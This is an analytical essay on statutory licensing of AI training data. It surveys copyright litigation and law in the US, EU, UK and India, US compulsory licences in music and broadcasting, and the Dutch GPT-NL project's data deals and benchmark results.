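# Could statutory licensing of training data favour public AI developers committed to safety?

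## Training data, copyright and public AI developers

A statutory (or compulsory) licence is a legal permission to use copyrighted works without the owner's consent, on fixed terms and for a set royalty. Record companies in the United States have recorded songs under one since 1909, and broadcasters in many countries rely on other statutory licences. An Indian government paper and a study for the European Parliament have proposed a similar licence for AI training, in which a developer builds a model from large quantities of text, images or sound.

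Much of the debate about a statutory licence concerns fair payment for writers and publishers, but a legislature that writes the terms can also choose who gets the licence and what they must do in return. It could offer universities, public agencies and non-profits lawful access to training data at a price they can afford. In return, it could require them to disclose what they trained on and test their models for danger. The value of this offer depends on what these developers are already allowed to do without a licence, which differs by country and changed in the United States, Britain and India during 2026.

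### Why training involves copying

To train a language model, a developer first gathers documents, mostly with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves them. Other software strips out menus and advertisements, removes duplicates, and splits the remaining text into tokens, short strings of characters that each correspond to a number. During training, the model predicts the next token in a sequence, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct token slightly more likely. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Each of these stages puts a copy of the text on a disk or in memory, and the weights sometimes retain a passage closely enough for the model to reproduce it.

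Copyright gives an owner control over reproduction. Copies made for training therefore need a legal basis, even if no person reads them and the developer deletes them afterwards.

Asking each owner for permission is impractical because training data contains too many works. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a text or takes a photograph, so no complete register of owners exists. If a clerk working 2,000 hours a year could trace an owner, agree terms and sign a contract in one hour, licensing a billion separately owned works would take 500,000 years of clerks' time, in addition to any licence fees. In practice, many pages share an owner, which reduces the work, but many owners cannot be traced. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, the legal scholar Sag (2026) points to ASCAP, the American society that licenses songs for composers, as proof that licensing can handle millions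 of rights, but argues that it "simply won't scale into the billions".

Rightsholders dispute this. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents them, told a New York court in October that robust licensing markets for AI training exist. Both sides can be right about different data. Sag accepts that a market is forming for concentrated, high-value sources such as the discussion site Reddit. A developer can sign a contract with Reddit or a news agency, but not with everyone who has ever kept a blog.

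### Five legal routes to data

The simplest alternative to asking copyright owners for permission is a text-and-data-mining exception, which allows copying for computer analysis without consent or payment. Japan's broad exception, in force since 2019, lets anyone, including companies, copy works for data analysis unless the copying would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. Some exceptions, including the European Union's for commercial developers, let owners opt out and regain the right to refuse by objecting in the proper form.

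A voluntary licence is an ordinary contract, which either side can decline. In October 2024 the Indian news agency ANI offered OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a licence for $7.5 million. They did not reach an agreement, and ANI sued OpenAI.

When there are many rightsholders, a collecting society can negotiate and license on their behalf, then collect and distribute the royalties. Its contracts ordinarily bind only its members. Under an extended collective licence, the law extends the society's agreement to rightsholders who never joined, though they can usually opt out. The National Library of Norway has used an agreement of this type with the society Kopinor to put most of the country's twentieth-century books online for readers in Norway.

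A statutory licence takes away the owner's power to refuse. The standard example is the American licence for recording songs. Once a song has appeared on a record with its owner's consent, any other musician may record it by paying the set rate. The five routes differ in whether the owner can refuse and in who sets the price, and only the statutory licence removes the power to refuse while still paying the owner.

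### The United States

American law has no specific rule on AI training. Courts instead apply fair use, a general defence, case by case, weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market. Under the first factor, judges mainly ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose. Developers therefore find out whether their copying was lawful only if someone sues them afterwards.

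Three authors sued Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in their case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, that training on the books was fair use but building a permanent library of copies from pirate websites was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) recounted. He also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books and scanning them, which left developers a lawful way to obtain books for training.

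Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and rejected objections that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the deal covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and that owners had claimed about 91% of them by then. About 43,000 books were therefore still unclaimed. Because the money compensated owners for piracy, it is a poor guide to what a licence to train would cost. No appeals court reviewed Alsup's view of training, which remains the opinion of one district judge.

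Vince Chhabria, a judge on the same court, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* the same month, but for different reasons. He suggested that models might harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, a theory now known as market dilution. Both judges limited their rulings to the evidence before them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The US Copyright Office had already concluded in May 2025 that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not.

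In the first appeals ruling on AI training, on 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that closed in 2021 because of the cost of the litigation, had built a search engine for lawyers. Its contractors wrote training questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service attach to court opinions. The court held that copyright protected 2,243 of these headnotes and that Ross had not made fair use of them. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, sets out the court's reasoning. Westlaw used headnotes to help people find law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same, so it made no difference that a model stood between the copy and the product. Ross used headnotes because that was easier than writing its questions from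 ten million free court opinions, but the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

It is unclear how far this ruling reaches, because Ross's system generated no text and the court stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case. Lawyers still expect litigants to test the reasoning in generative AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect a form of words when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

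For a public developer, the important factor is what the model is for. A university that trains a general model on legal text along with everything else is doing something very different from Ross. A public agency that trained a free legal search engine on Westlaw's headnotes would be much closer to Ross, because it too would be replacing the product it had copied. Its non-commercial purpose would count somewhat in its favour.

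The larger dispute is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is overseeing the combined suits of newspapers and authors against OpenAI. On 1 September 2026 the US Department of Justice filed a non-binding statement urging Stein to find that training is fair use. It argued that only the largest technology companies could afford licence fees, and warned against handing them "an oligopoly on LLM [large language model] training" (quoted in Albanese (2026), *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). In a footnote the department took no position on whether a licensing regime would be feasible.

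If American courts decide that training on copyrighted work is fair use, developers will have no reason to pay for a statutory licence, and Congress would have to override fair use before it could attach conditions to one. If the courts decide otherwise, the department's worry about oligopoly becomes an argument for a licence with a low, fixed price.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

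The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. Under Article 3, research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may copy works to which they have lawful access for scientific research, and neither contracts nor opt-outs can override this right. A research organisation is a university, institute or other body whose main aim is research, if it works on a non-profit basis, reinvests its profits, or serves a public-interest mission that the state recognises. A company with decisive influence over the body may not have preferential access to its results. Article 4 covers everyone else and every purpose, but copyright owners can opt out, and for works online they must do so in machine-readable form.

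European law thus already favours public researchers over companies, but within limits. The exception requires lawful access, so a university must still buy the book or pay for access to paywalled work. It covers copying but not publishing the resulting dataset. It is also unclear how far "scientific research" extends once a university releases a model for businesses to build on. A German appeals court in Hamburg gave researchers some reassurance in December 2025, when it sided with LAION, a non-profit that compiles free datasets for image models, against a photographer whose picture LAION had downloaded and analysed. A month earlier, a Munich court had been stricter with OpenAI, holding that song lyrics memorised by a model count as copies and that the exceptions do not cover them.

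The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires developers of general-purpose models to respect Article 4 opt-outs. Its Recital 106 applies that expectation wherever the training took place. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts the American filing with this recital. The two conflict because a developer that trained in California under fair use might still have to honour a French newspaper's opt-out before offering its model in France. A recital guides how a law is interpreted but is not binding by itself, so it is uncertain how far the rule applies to training outside the EU.

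British copyright law has a narrow exception that, since 2014, has let anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, provided the research is non-commercial and they don't pass the copy on without the owner's permission. Late in 2024 the government said it preferred a European-style exception for commercial developers that would let rights holders opt out. Musicians, authors and publishers campaigned against this, and Parliament required ministers to report on the issue. In March 2026 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee urged ministers to rule out a new commercial exception and to build a licensing market with strong transparency duties. In its own report that month, the government dropped its preference for an opt-out without replacing it with another reform. A British university can therefore train a model for research, but it takes a legal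 risk if it gives that model to a hospital trust or a start-up for everyday use.

### India

On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop using ANI's articles. This ruling is the one most directly at odds with a statutory licence, which India's government has proposed. The decision is provisional, because Justice Amit Bansal was deciding only whether to grant an injunction before trial. He recorded that his findings would have no bearing on the final outcome.

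Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, a law firm's reading of the full text, explains the reasoning. OpenAI admitted that it had stored ANI's works at least temporarily during training. Under the Indian Copyright Act, electronic storage is reproduction, and the Act does not distinguish between temporary and permanent copies. OpenAI therefore needed a defence and found one in fair dealing, which in India covers a closed list of purposes, one of which is "private or personal use, including research". Bansal held that "private" can describe a company's closed system, and that research need not involve humans and can have a commercial aim. Geist explains in *From CCH to ChatGPT* that this view of commercial research rests largely on a 2004 Canadian Supreme Court decision about lawyers' photocopies.

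Bansal then considered whether the dealing was fair by asking whether OpenAI used the articles only for training, whether the use harmed ANI's business, and whether it served the public. OpenAI prevailed on all three questions. It won the second largely because ANI brought no evidence of lost subscribers or revenue, so a claimant with better records might do better. ANI has appealed, arguing that the judge imported American fair use into a statute that provides only for fair dealing, and in September the court asked OpenAI to respond, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

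Bansal also observed that building a language model would become economically unviable if training required licences from multiple sources. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, treats this as a break with the government's licensing paper. The break is smaller than it looks, because the remark applies to developers having to bargain with every owner in turn, and a single statutory licence would remove that burden.

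Another part of the reasoning should worry public developers more. According to Bansal, the use was private because the articles were stored in a closed space accessible to the models but not to people. Intepat infers that a system giving outsiders access to the stored texts would not count as private use. Many public projects publish their training data so that others can inspect it. In India, as in Britain and the EU, the law is more lenient towards a developer that copies works and keeps the copies to itself than towards one that shares them. A statutory licence could be written to cover sharing as well.

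### Who the public builders are

A public builder is a university, public agency or non-profit that trains general-purpose AI models for public use. Several exist, and they are small. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of about twenty European universities, companies and computing centres, has a budget of €37.4 million, more than half of it from the EU. Its company members would not count as public builders on their own. The Swiss AI Initiative, led by the technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne, released its Apertus model in September 2025 and has a grant of 20 million Swiss francs, plus time on a national supercomputer. GPT-NL, a Dutch project that set out to use only lawfully acquired data, started with €13.5 million of government money. The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit that makes the OLMo models, is the best funded of the four. It leads a five-year project to which the US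 National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia have committed $152 million.

OpenEuroLLM's whole budget, roughly $43 million, would pay for about 14,000 books at the rate of the *Bartz* settlement. Licensing a single news agency, ANI, at its asking price would take about a sixth of that budget. A book licence should cost less than the *Bartz* rate, which was compensation for piracy. Still, a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, can absorb such bills, while a public developer must choose between paying them and paying for staff and computing time.

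### What "committed to safety" and "favour" could mean

Being public does not make an AI developer careful, although people who argue for helping public developers often assume that they are more careful than private ones. The phrase "committed to safety" also covers three quite different situations.

A developer's commitment to safety may mean a promise, a legal duty or an audited practice. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks, but nobody could fine them for falling short. The AI Act imposes a legal duty on developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them for serious dangers and report incidents. It presumes such risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Most public models fall below that threshold. The largest version of Apertus, for example, has 70 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion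 tokens. At a standard estimate of six operations per weight per token, its training took 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. In an audited practice, outsiders with access to the model check what the developer has done and can publish what they find. A licence could require any of the three, but a promise is by far the easiest for a developer to give.

"Favour" is also vague. It could mean that a licence gives public developers access to data they cannot lawfully or practically use today. The value of that access varies by country. A European university that is already allowed to copy whatever it can lawfully read would gain mainly the right to share data and to release models for uses beyond research. A British university would gain a good deal more. In every country, legal permission is of limited use unless someone supplies the files.

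A licence might instead give public developers better terms than frontier developers, such as a lower royalty or none. This could help public developers even where everyone has access to the data, because it would lower their relative costs. The advantage would be small unless data made up a large share of those costs, and companies would have an incentive to route their training through a cooperating university.

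Alternatively, the law might withhold access from any developer, public or private, that refuses the safety conditions. This is the most ambitious version, and the one that present law most obstructs. A company that disliked the conditions could train in the United States and claim fair use, rely on Europe's exception for works whose owners have not opted out, or buy data privately. To withhold data from such a company, a legislature would have to narrow these routes as well as create a statutory licence.

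## Compulsory licences in music and broadcasting

### The player piano

A player piano plays a tune from a roll of paper with holes punched in it. In the early 1900s, manufacturers sold rolls of popular songs without paying the composers, and the publisher White-Smith sued one manufacturer, the Apollo Company. The US Supreme Court sided with Apollo in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908). It held that the holes were not a form of writing, so copyright did not cover them (Paul, 2024, *Punched Holes*).

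The justices added that Congress could change this, and it did so in the Copyright Act of 1909. If Congress had simply given composers a right to refuse, the Aeolian Company, a leading maker of player pianos, could have stopped its competitors from making rolls of many popular songs, because it had been buying exclusive rights from music publishers. Congress therefore gave composers a right over mechanical copies of their songs but attached a compulsory licence to it. Once an owner had allowed one mechanical version of a song, anyone else could make another for two cents a copy. According to Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018), the licence was widely understood as a way to stop another Aeolian from dominating the market.

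This bargain left composers better off than the year before, when piano rolls earned them nothing. They lost no power to refuse, because the Supreme Court had just ruled that they had none. Many writers and publishers today, by contrast, believe they already have the right to refuse AI training, so a statutory licence would look like the 1909 bargain to them only if the courts first decided that training is fair use.

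### Recording a song under section 115

The 1909 licence is now section 115 of the copyright title of the U.S. Code. Congress last overhauled it in the Music Modernization Act of 2018, which kept song-by-song licences for physical records and gave streaming and download services a new blanket licence covering every eligible song.

A band that wants to release its own version of a song on vinyl can use the compulsory licence only after the song's authorised first release, as in 1909, so songwriters still control that release. The band may rearrange the song to suit its style but may not change the basic melody. The licence covers only the song, so copying someone else's recording would also require its owner's permission.

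The band must send the song's owner a notice of intention within 30 days of making the records and before distributing any of them. If the Copyright Office's public records do not identify the owner, the band can file the notice with the Office instead. Owners get no royalties for copies made before their names appear in the Office's records. A band that sends no notice cannot use the licence, and infringes copyright unless it makes a private deal.

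The band then pays a published rate for every copy it distributes. It must pay by the twentieth of the following month and include a statement made under oath, and an accountant must certify its yearly accounts. If the money or the accounts do not arrive, the owner can send a warning. If the band does not correct the failure within 30 days, the licence ends automatically and the owner can sue over every unpaid copy.

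The procedure is quicker for a streaming service. It sends one notice to the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit body run by publishers and songwriters, and receives a licence for every eligible song. The collective has 30 days to reject the notice, and can do so only if the service or its notice does not meet the legal requirements, or if the collective terminated the service's licence in the previous three years. The service gets 30 days to correct a faulty notice and can ask a federal court to review a rejection afresh. The collective therefore cannot reject a new service just because its members would rather deal with another one.

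Each month the service reports which recordings it played and how often, and pays what it owes. The collective can audit the service's books once every three years and normally bears the cost, but the service pays for the audit if it finds an underpayment of 10% or more. A service defaults by missing a report or a payment, by sending seriously deficient data, or by refusing to comply with any other material term for 60 days after a written notice. It then has 60 days to remedy the default before it loses the licence.

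A legislature could use that last ground for default to enforce non-financial obligations on AI developers, such as a duty to test a model. But the threat of losing the licence works on a streaming service because it needs the songs every day. A developer that lost its licence after training could keep using the model unless the law also prohibited that.

The 2018 Act is an imperfect template in other ways. Joe Keeley, who led the negotiations over it as a congressional lawyer, discusses them in *Past, Present and Future of Copyright Licensing* (2025), a symposium volume by Kaufman, Huss-Ekerhult and colleagues. Everyone in the negotiations already accepted that streaming services needed a licence, so they argued only about whom to pay and how to set the rate. The Act also covered one kind of work and one group of users. AI developers want nearly every kind of work and do not accept that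 they need a licence. Keeley expects neither side to negotiate seriously before the Supreme Court rules on fair use.

### The Copyright Royalty Board

Congress wrote the original two-cent rate into the statute and kept it there until 1976, when it raised the rate to 2.75 cents. Consumer prices had risen about sixfold by then. Congress has since tried three ways of keeping rates up to date, which Steve Ruwe, a judge on the present board, describes in Kaufman and colleagues' volume. From 1978 a tribunal of presidential appointees adjusted the rates. In 1993 Congress replaced it with panels of arbitrators assembled for each case. Critics complained that the panels were unpredictable, lacked expertise and were expensive, since the parties to a rate dispute had to pay each arbitrator between $200 and $400 an hour.

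The Copyright Royalty Board, which took over in 2005, has three judges whom the Librarian of Congress appoints for staggered six-year terms. One must know copyright law well and another must know economics. The Board usually reviews each rate every five years. A proceeding begins with three months of negotiation between owners and users. If some of them settle, the Board can adopt their agreement as the rate for everyone. Otherwise it holds a trial. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, checks the decision for legal errors, and the losing side can appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington.

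These trials are large. The Board's hearing on internet radio rates for 2016 to 2020 lasted more than five weeks, with 47 witnesses (16 of them experts) and over 12,000 pages of exhibits. Each party pays its own costs. A university that could not afford the economists and lawyers would still be bound by the result, which might be a settlement large companies negotiated to suit themselves. Any similar board for AI training would need to give small users a cheap way to be heard.

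For both songs and recordings, the judges must set the rate that a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed in a market. The licence has replaced that market, so the judges have to imagine it. They consider comparable voluntary deals, whether the service displaces or promotes other sales, and what each side contributes in creativity, technology, investment and risk.

In the internet radio case, the judges also had to decide how competitive the imagined market should be. David Strickler, the Board's economics judge, explains the problem in Kaufman and colleagues' volume. A music service needs the catalogues of all the major record companies, because listeners will not accept Sony's recordings as a replacement for Universal's. Each company can therefore charge as if the whole service depended on it, and their combined price can be higher than a monopolist would charge.

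Suppose, for example, that 120 people would use a service if it were free, that each extra dollar on the price drives one of them away, and that licence fees make up the whole price. A single owner of all the recordings would earn most by charging $60, which leaves 60 listeners and brings in $3,600. If the recordings are instead divided among three companies that set their fees separately, and the service needs a licence from each, every company will settle on $30, because none gains by changing its fee while the others keep theirs. The price rises to $90, only 30 listeners remain, and the three companies together earn $2,700, so both listeners and companies are worse off than under a single owner.

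The judges decided that the law required them to remove this premium and set rates as if the market were "effectively competitive". SoundExchange, which collects royalties for record companies and performers, objected that no clear line separates a competitive rate from an uncompetitive one. The judges replied that competition is a matter of degree, and the appeals court upheld their decision.

### Public broadcasters

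Section 118 is the closest precedent for a licence that favours public AI developers, because only non-commercial broadcasters and the non-profits that make programmes for them can use it. It covers published pictures, sculptures and music, except dramatic musical works such as operas.

Public broadcasters asked Congress for a compulsory licence in 1975, arguing that clearing rights one at a time was slow and costly. Authors and publishers replied that public broadcasting now competed with commercial stations and that voluntary agreements would be enough. In a report reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, the House committee accepted that public broadcasters' limited funds and repeated use of programmes justified special treatment. But it did not intend copyright owners to subsidise public broadcasting, and wanted them to receive a fair return that did not unfairly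 burden the stations.

In practice the stations pay little. The current rates are in eCFR's *Use of Certain Copyrighted Works in Connection with Noncommercial Educational Broadcasting* (2007), the official regulations as amended to August 2026. In 2026 a college radio station outside the National Public Radio network owes ASCAP and BMI, two societies that license songs, $421 each if the college has fewer than 1,000 full-time students and $1,090 each if it has 20,000 or more. It also owes $205 to each of two smaller societies, so a station at a very large university can play music from all four repertoires for $2,590 a year. Other public radio stations pay according to how many people live within range, and those that broadcast mostly talk pay less.

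College stations also have light reporting duties. Each society can request one week of playlists a year from a station, and from no more than ten stations in any year, while streaming services must report every month on every recording. Congress and the Board have lowered the price and the paperwork for a class of users they want to help, and a licence for public AI developers could do the same.

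The section also lets a school or public body record a programme as it is broadcast and show it for up to seven days. It must then destroy the copy, or it infringes copyright. A broadcaster that supplied the recording is not liable if it told the school or body about this rule. A public developer that released a model or dataset under conditions would want similar protection from liability for what people who downloaded it did with it.

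However, section 118 leaves out the material that developers most need to train language models. The Senate's version would have covered non-dramatic literary works, which include novels, essays and poems. The House committee removed them because it feared authors would lose control over how and where others used their work, which it saw as a violation of artistic freedom. Authors and publishers had assured the committee that they could arrange readings on public broadcasts through private negotiation. Writers who oppose a statutory licence for AI training make much the same argument about control today, and Congress accepted it in 1976 even though the users were non-profit stations reading books aloud.

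### Cable television

Early cable companies picked up broadcast television signals and relayed them to subscribers. Each channel carried programmes with many owners, and a cable company had no practical way to get permission from them all. Section 111 of the U.S. Copyright Act therefore gives cable systems a statutory licence, but only where the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allow them to carry the signal. A system that wilfully or repeatedly carries a signal the rules do not allow infringes copyright, even if it has paid the royalty.

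The cable licence is a useful precedent for a safety condition. The statute lets the agency responsible for broadcasting, rather than the Copyright Office, decide which stations a cable system should carry. A licence for AI training could similarly cover only developers that comply with the rules of an AI safety regulator. The regulator could update its rules without asking the legislature to amend copyright law. Copyright owners would also have a reason to watch for violations, since any breach would let them sue.

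Under this arrangement, copyright owners would have a financial interest in finding breaches, and might spend more effort on technical violations by rich companies than on dangerous conduct by poor ones. Safety rules would also be much harder to apply than the cable rules, because a court can establish whether a cable system carried a particular station, while whether a developer tested a model properly is often a matter of judgement.

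Section 111 charges small operators less. A large system pays a percentage of what subscribers pay for its basic service, and the percentage rises with the number of stations it imports from outside their local areas. Under the statute's rates, which the Board can adjust, a system with $1 million in receipts over six months and two full imported signals would owe 1.765%, or $17,650. A system with receipts of $263,800 or less pays 0.5%, however many stations it imports, after subtracting from its receipts the amount by which they fall short of $263,800. With $200,000 in receipts, it subtracts $63,800 and pays 0.5% of the remaining $136,200, or $681.

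A public body or non-profit organisation that is not a cable system may relay broadcasts without a licence or payment if it seeks no commercial advantage and charges its users no more than its costs. Congress thus used both a discount and a complete exemption in the same section.

Cheap and certain access also attracts businesses that Congress did not have in mind. The U.S. Copyright Office opened an inquiry in 1986 and observed in a later notice that many other providers of broadcast signals had tried to qualify as cable systems to get the licence. A licence reserved for public AI developers would attract companies in the same way, so it would need a tight definition of who qualifies.

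### Webcasters

Section 114 deals with recordings played over the internet. Traditional US radio stations pay record companies nothing to play their recordings over the air. On-demand services such as Spotify must negotiate with each record company. Internet radio stations, known as webcasters, do not let listeners choose individual songs, and they can use a statutory licence instead.

To keep the licence, a webcaster must follow the rules in the U.S. Code's *Scope of exclusive rights in sound recordings*. It may not publish its playlist in advance, and in any three hours it can play at most three tracks from one album, or four by one artist. A programme that listeners can replay must last at least five hours and can stay online for no more than two weeks. The webcaster must also display the title and artist while each song plays, work from lawfully made recordings, and not encourage listeners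 to make copies. If it breaks these rules, the licence no longer covers it and it needs the owners' permission.

Several of these terms have counterparts in AI. A licence could require a developer to train only on lawfully obtained copies, which would adopt the distinction Judge Alsup drew in *Bartz* between bought and pirated books. It could also require the developer to tell users which works it had trained on, or to prevent its model from reproducing them. Section 114 shows that a copyright licence can regulate the design of the licensee's product as well as the payment.

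But the rules on webcasters protect record sales. Congress worried that listeners would record songs or wait for a particular track instead of buying the album. The FCC's carriage rules concern the television market, and the seven-day limit in section 118 protects the owners of the programmes. None of these licences requires a licensee to show that its product is safe for the public. Sections 111 and 114 are precedents for how a safety condition could work legally, but they don't show whether a copyright licence is a good way to make developers test for dangerous capabilities.

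Section 114 also requires the Board to set different rates for different types of service, each with a minimum fee. But when the Librarian of Congress set the first rates in July 2002, many small stations faced bills they could not pay. That December, Congress suspended payments by non-commercial webcasters until June 2003 and let small commercial ones delay theirs while they negotiated with SoundExchange. Further laws in 2008 and 2009 allowed SoundExchange to make new agreements that bound every record company and performer. For commercial webcasters, these agreements could base payment on revenue or expenses instead of the number of songs played, which helps a station with many listeners and little income.

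Congress also barred anyone from using these agreements as evidence in later rate cases unless both sides agreed otherwise. It described them as compromises driven by webcasters' "unique business, economic and political circumstances". Record companies could therefore offer a small station a discount without fearing that Pandora would cite it in the next hearing. A legislature that wanted owners to give universities cheap access to training data could copy this rule, since publishers will hesitate to offer anyone a low price if frontier developers can then demand it too.

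Non-commercial webcasters still have their own rates. For 2021 to 2025 the Board set a flat fee of $1,000 a year per channel for audiences below 159,140 listener-hours a month, which is about 218 people listening around the clock. Stations with larger audiences paid more. For the settlement agreements, the statute defined a non-commercial webcaster as a tax-exempt organisation, one that had applied for exemption in good faith, or a government body operating exclusively for public purposes. This would be a reasonable first draft for defining a public builder, but it depends only on the organisation's legal form. A university could meet it while training a model mainly for the benefit of a corporate partner. The European research exception is stricter about such partners.

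### Whether set rates are too low

Record companies, publishers and groups representing musicians usually oppose new statutory licences. According to Complete Music Update's *EU report says statutory licensing is the best way to balance copyright* (2025), they mainly fear that users will pay less than under individually negotiated deals.

This fear is well founded. Sections 114 and 115 still allow private agreements between owners and users, but a user who can fall back on the statutory rate has little reason to pay more unless the owner offers something extra, so the rate tends to become a ceiling. Owners cannot refuse to license their work at that rate, even if it is too low. The two-cent rate lasted nearly seventy years, and regular reviews have not entirely solved the problem. The rate for a song of ordinary length on a CD or download stayed at 9.1 cents from 2006 until 2022, and rose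 to 12 cents only in 2023.

It is harder to say how far a set rate falls below the market rate when the market is not competitive. In the example of the three record companies, a board that cut the total fee from $90 to $60 would set a rate a third below the market's, but the companies would earn more in total. The Board's reasoning is strongest for music, where a few companies own recordings that every service needs. It applies less well to a novelist or a small newspaper, whose work a developer could leave out with no noticeable effect. Such owners have little market power for a board to correct, so a low rate would only reduce what they earn.

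Small owners may still prefer a statutory licence to private licensing. Complete Music Update suggests that independent labels and musicians could be better off under one even if AI companies paid less overall, because the private deals now emerging may mostly benefit the major record companies. An independent musician has far less bargaining power than a large AI company and may get no offer at all.

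Defenders of these licences also point to the companies they let into the market. After 1909, a new maker of piano rolls or records could use any song that had already appeared in mechanical form, whatever contracts its larger competitors had signed. A new webcaster can play recordings from every major label without their permission, whereas a new on-demand service needs Sony's agreement to offer Sony's catalogue. These examples are persuasive evidence that a statutory licence stops owners from blocking newcomers, but weaker evidence that small newcomers will thrive. Large companies can use the same licence, and the webcasters of 2002 had the access they needed but could not afford the rate.

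Congress has also used a milder remedy against exclusive deals. On-demand services have no statutory licence for recordings, but section 114 generally limits their exclusive licences to 12 months, or 24 months if the owner has no more than 1,000 recordings. The limit does not apply if the owner has already licensed a substantial part of its catalogue to at least five services. A similar limit on training-data deals would stop a frontier developer from getting long-term exclusive rights to a newspaper archive, as Aeolian tried to do with songs. The newspaper could still refuse to license its archive or set its own price, so a public developer with little money might go without it.

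## What copyrighted data adds to a public model

Losing a newspaper archive hurts a public developer only if the archive would have improved its model. The fullest evidence comes from a Dutch public project that trained only on data it had permission to use. Several experiments help separate the effect of the data from other causes.

### GPT-NL and the Dutch newspapers

GPT-NL is a language model for Dutch and English. TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, has been building it since 2023 with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the computing cooperative of Dutch universities. The team used only text that was out of copyright, carried a permissive open licence or came with the owner's agreement. This ruled out most of the web and was stricter than the law requires, since the team could have relied on Article 4, the EU exception with an opt-out. The team also left out Wikipedia,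 because it feared that its share-alike licence might oblige them to release the finished model as open source.

In July 2025 members of NDP Nieuwsmedia, the trade association of commercial news publishers, agreed to supply GPT-NL with archives from more than 30 national and regional titles, and the news agency ANP joined them. According to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), the archives came to more than 20 billion tokens, which the project expected to double its high-quality Dutch text. The publishers worried about what would happen to their articles inside a model, so the project added safeguards against extracting them. The team cannot retrain the model every time a publisher withdraws, according to TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026). Instead, it either takes measures to keep the publisher's content out of the model's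 answers or keeps paying the publisher until it launches a new version.

GPT-NL could not afford to pay data owners in advance. In slides from September 2025, the project explained that upfront licences would have cost millions of euros, and promised data owners half of the revenue from commercial licences instead (GPT-NL, 2025). All the data owners, including those outside the news business, share this half, and the other half pays for further development. A provider can take access to the model instead of money. The Dutch authors' union has pointed out that it is unclear whether the journalists who wrote the articles will receive anything.

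This agreement needed no statute, because one association represented most of the publishers and the developer was a non-profit from their own country that planned to sell a summarising tool to ministries and banks. A statutory licence would matter more for novelists, small websites and foreign publishers, since a team of about 25 people could never have negotiated with them one by one.

### How well the model performs

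*System Architecture Document Training Pipeline* (de Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 549 billion tokens, of which 42% were computer code and only 11%, or 61 billion, were Dutch. Between June and December 2025, the team trained a model with 26 billion weights on the full collection three times, then briefly on the best texts, for a total of 1.9 trillion tokens.

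The team then ran EuroEval, a standard set of tests for European languages. The model scored 90% at judging whether Dutch book reviews were positive and 51% at reading comprehension. It scored 2 on general knowledge and −2 on common sense, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. These tests require single-letter answers, and the team had not yet trained the model to follow instructions, so the scores may understate its abilities. In English tests during training, it correctly answered about 80% of questions on everyday physical reasoning, where guessing would give 50%.

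The newspapers arrived after the first pass through the data, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The archives and other new material tripled the amount of high-quality Dutch text, from 15 to 46 billion tokens. The model became better at predicting Dutch text, but its score on Dutch knowledge questions stayed close to chance. The newspapers' effect can't be isolated, because the team also nearly tripled the amount of code at that point and the model had trained for longer.

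The evidence on summarising, the main task the team designed the model for, is mixed. GPT-NL (2026) claimed that the model's early results beat those of comparable models such as OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's open model. But de Oliveira Filho and colleagues had earlier compared the two before instruction training and found OLMo 2 consistently better in every category of task, though their version of GPT-NL had completed only two of its three training passes.

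### Did refusing web data hold GPT-NL back?

Edwin Rijgersberg, who led the Forensic Institute's part of the project until September 2025, published an analysis of these scores in June 2026. He compared GPT-NL with GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral Small 3.2 on four Dutch tests. On each test, at least two of the three models scored higher than GPT-NL. The project had aimed to match Llama 2 7B or GPT-3, both years old by then.

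In *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank, compared GPT-NL with the smaller version of the Swiss model Apertus, which has 8 billion weights. Apertus's developers used the open web but removed pages from sites that had opted out, including pages crawled before the owner objected. They also left some tokens out of the training calculation to make it harder for the model to memorise passages. Apertus-8B beat GPT-NL on all four tests, scoring 41 to GPT-NL's 2 on Dutch knowledge.

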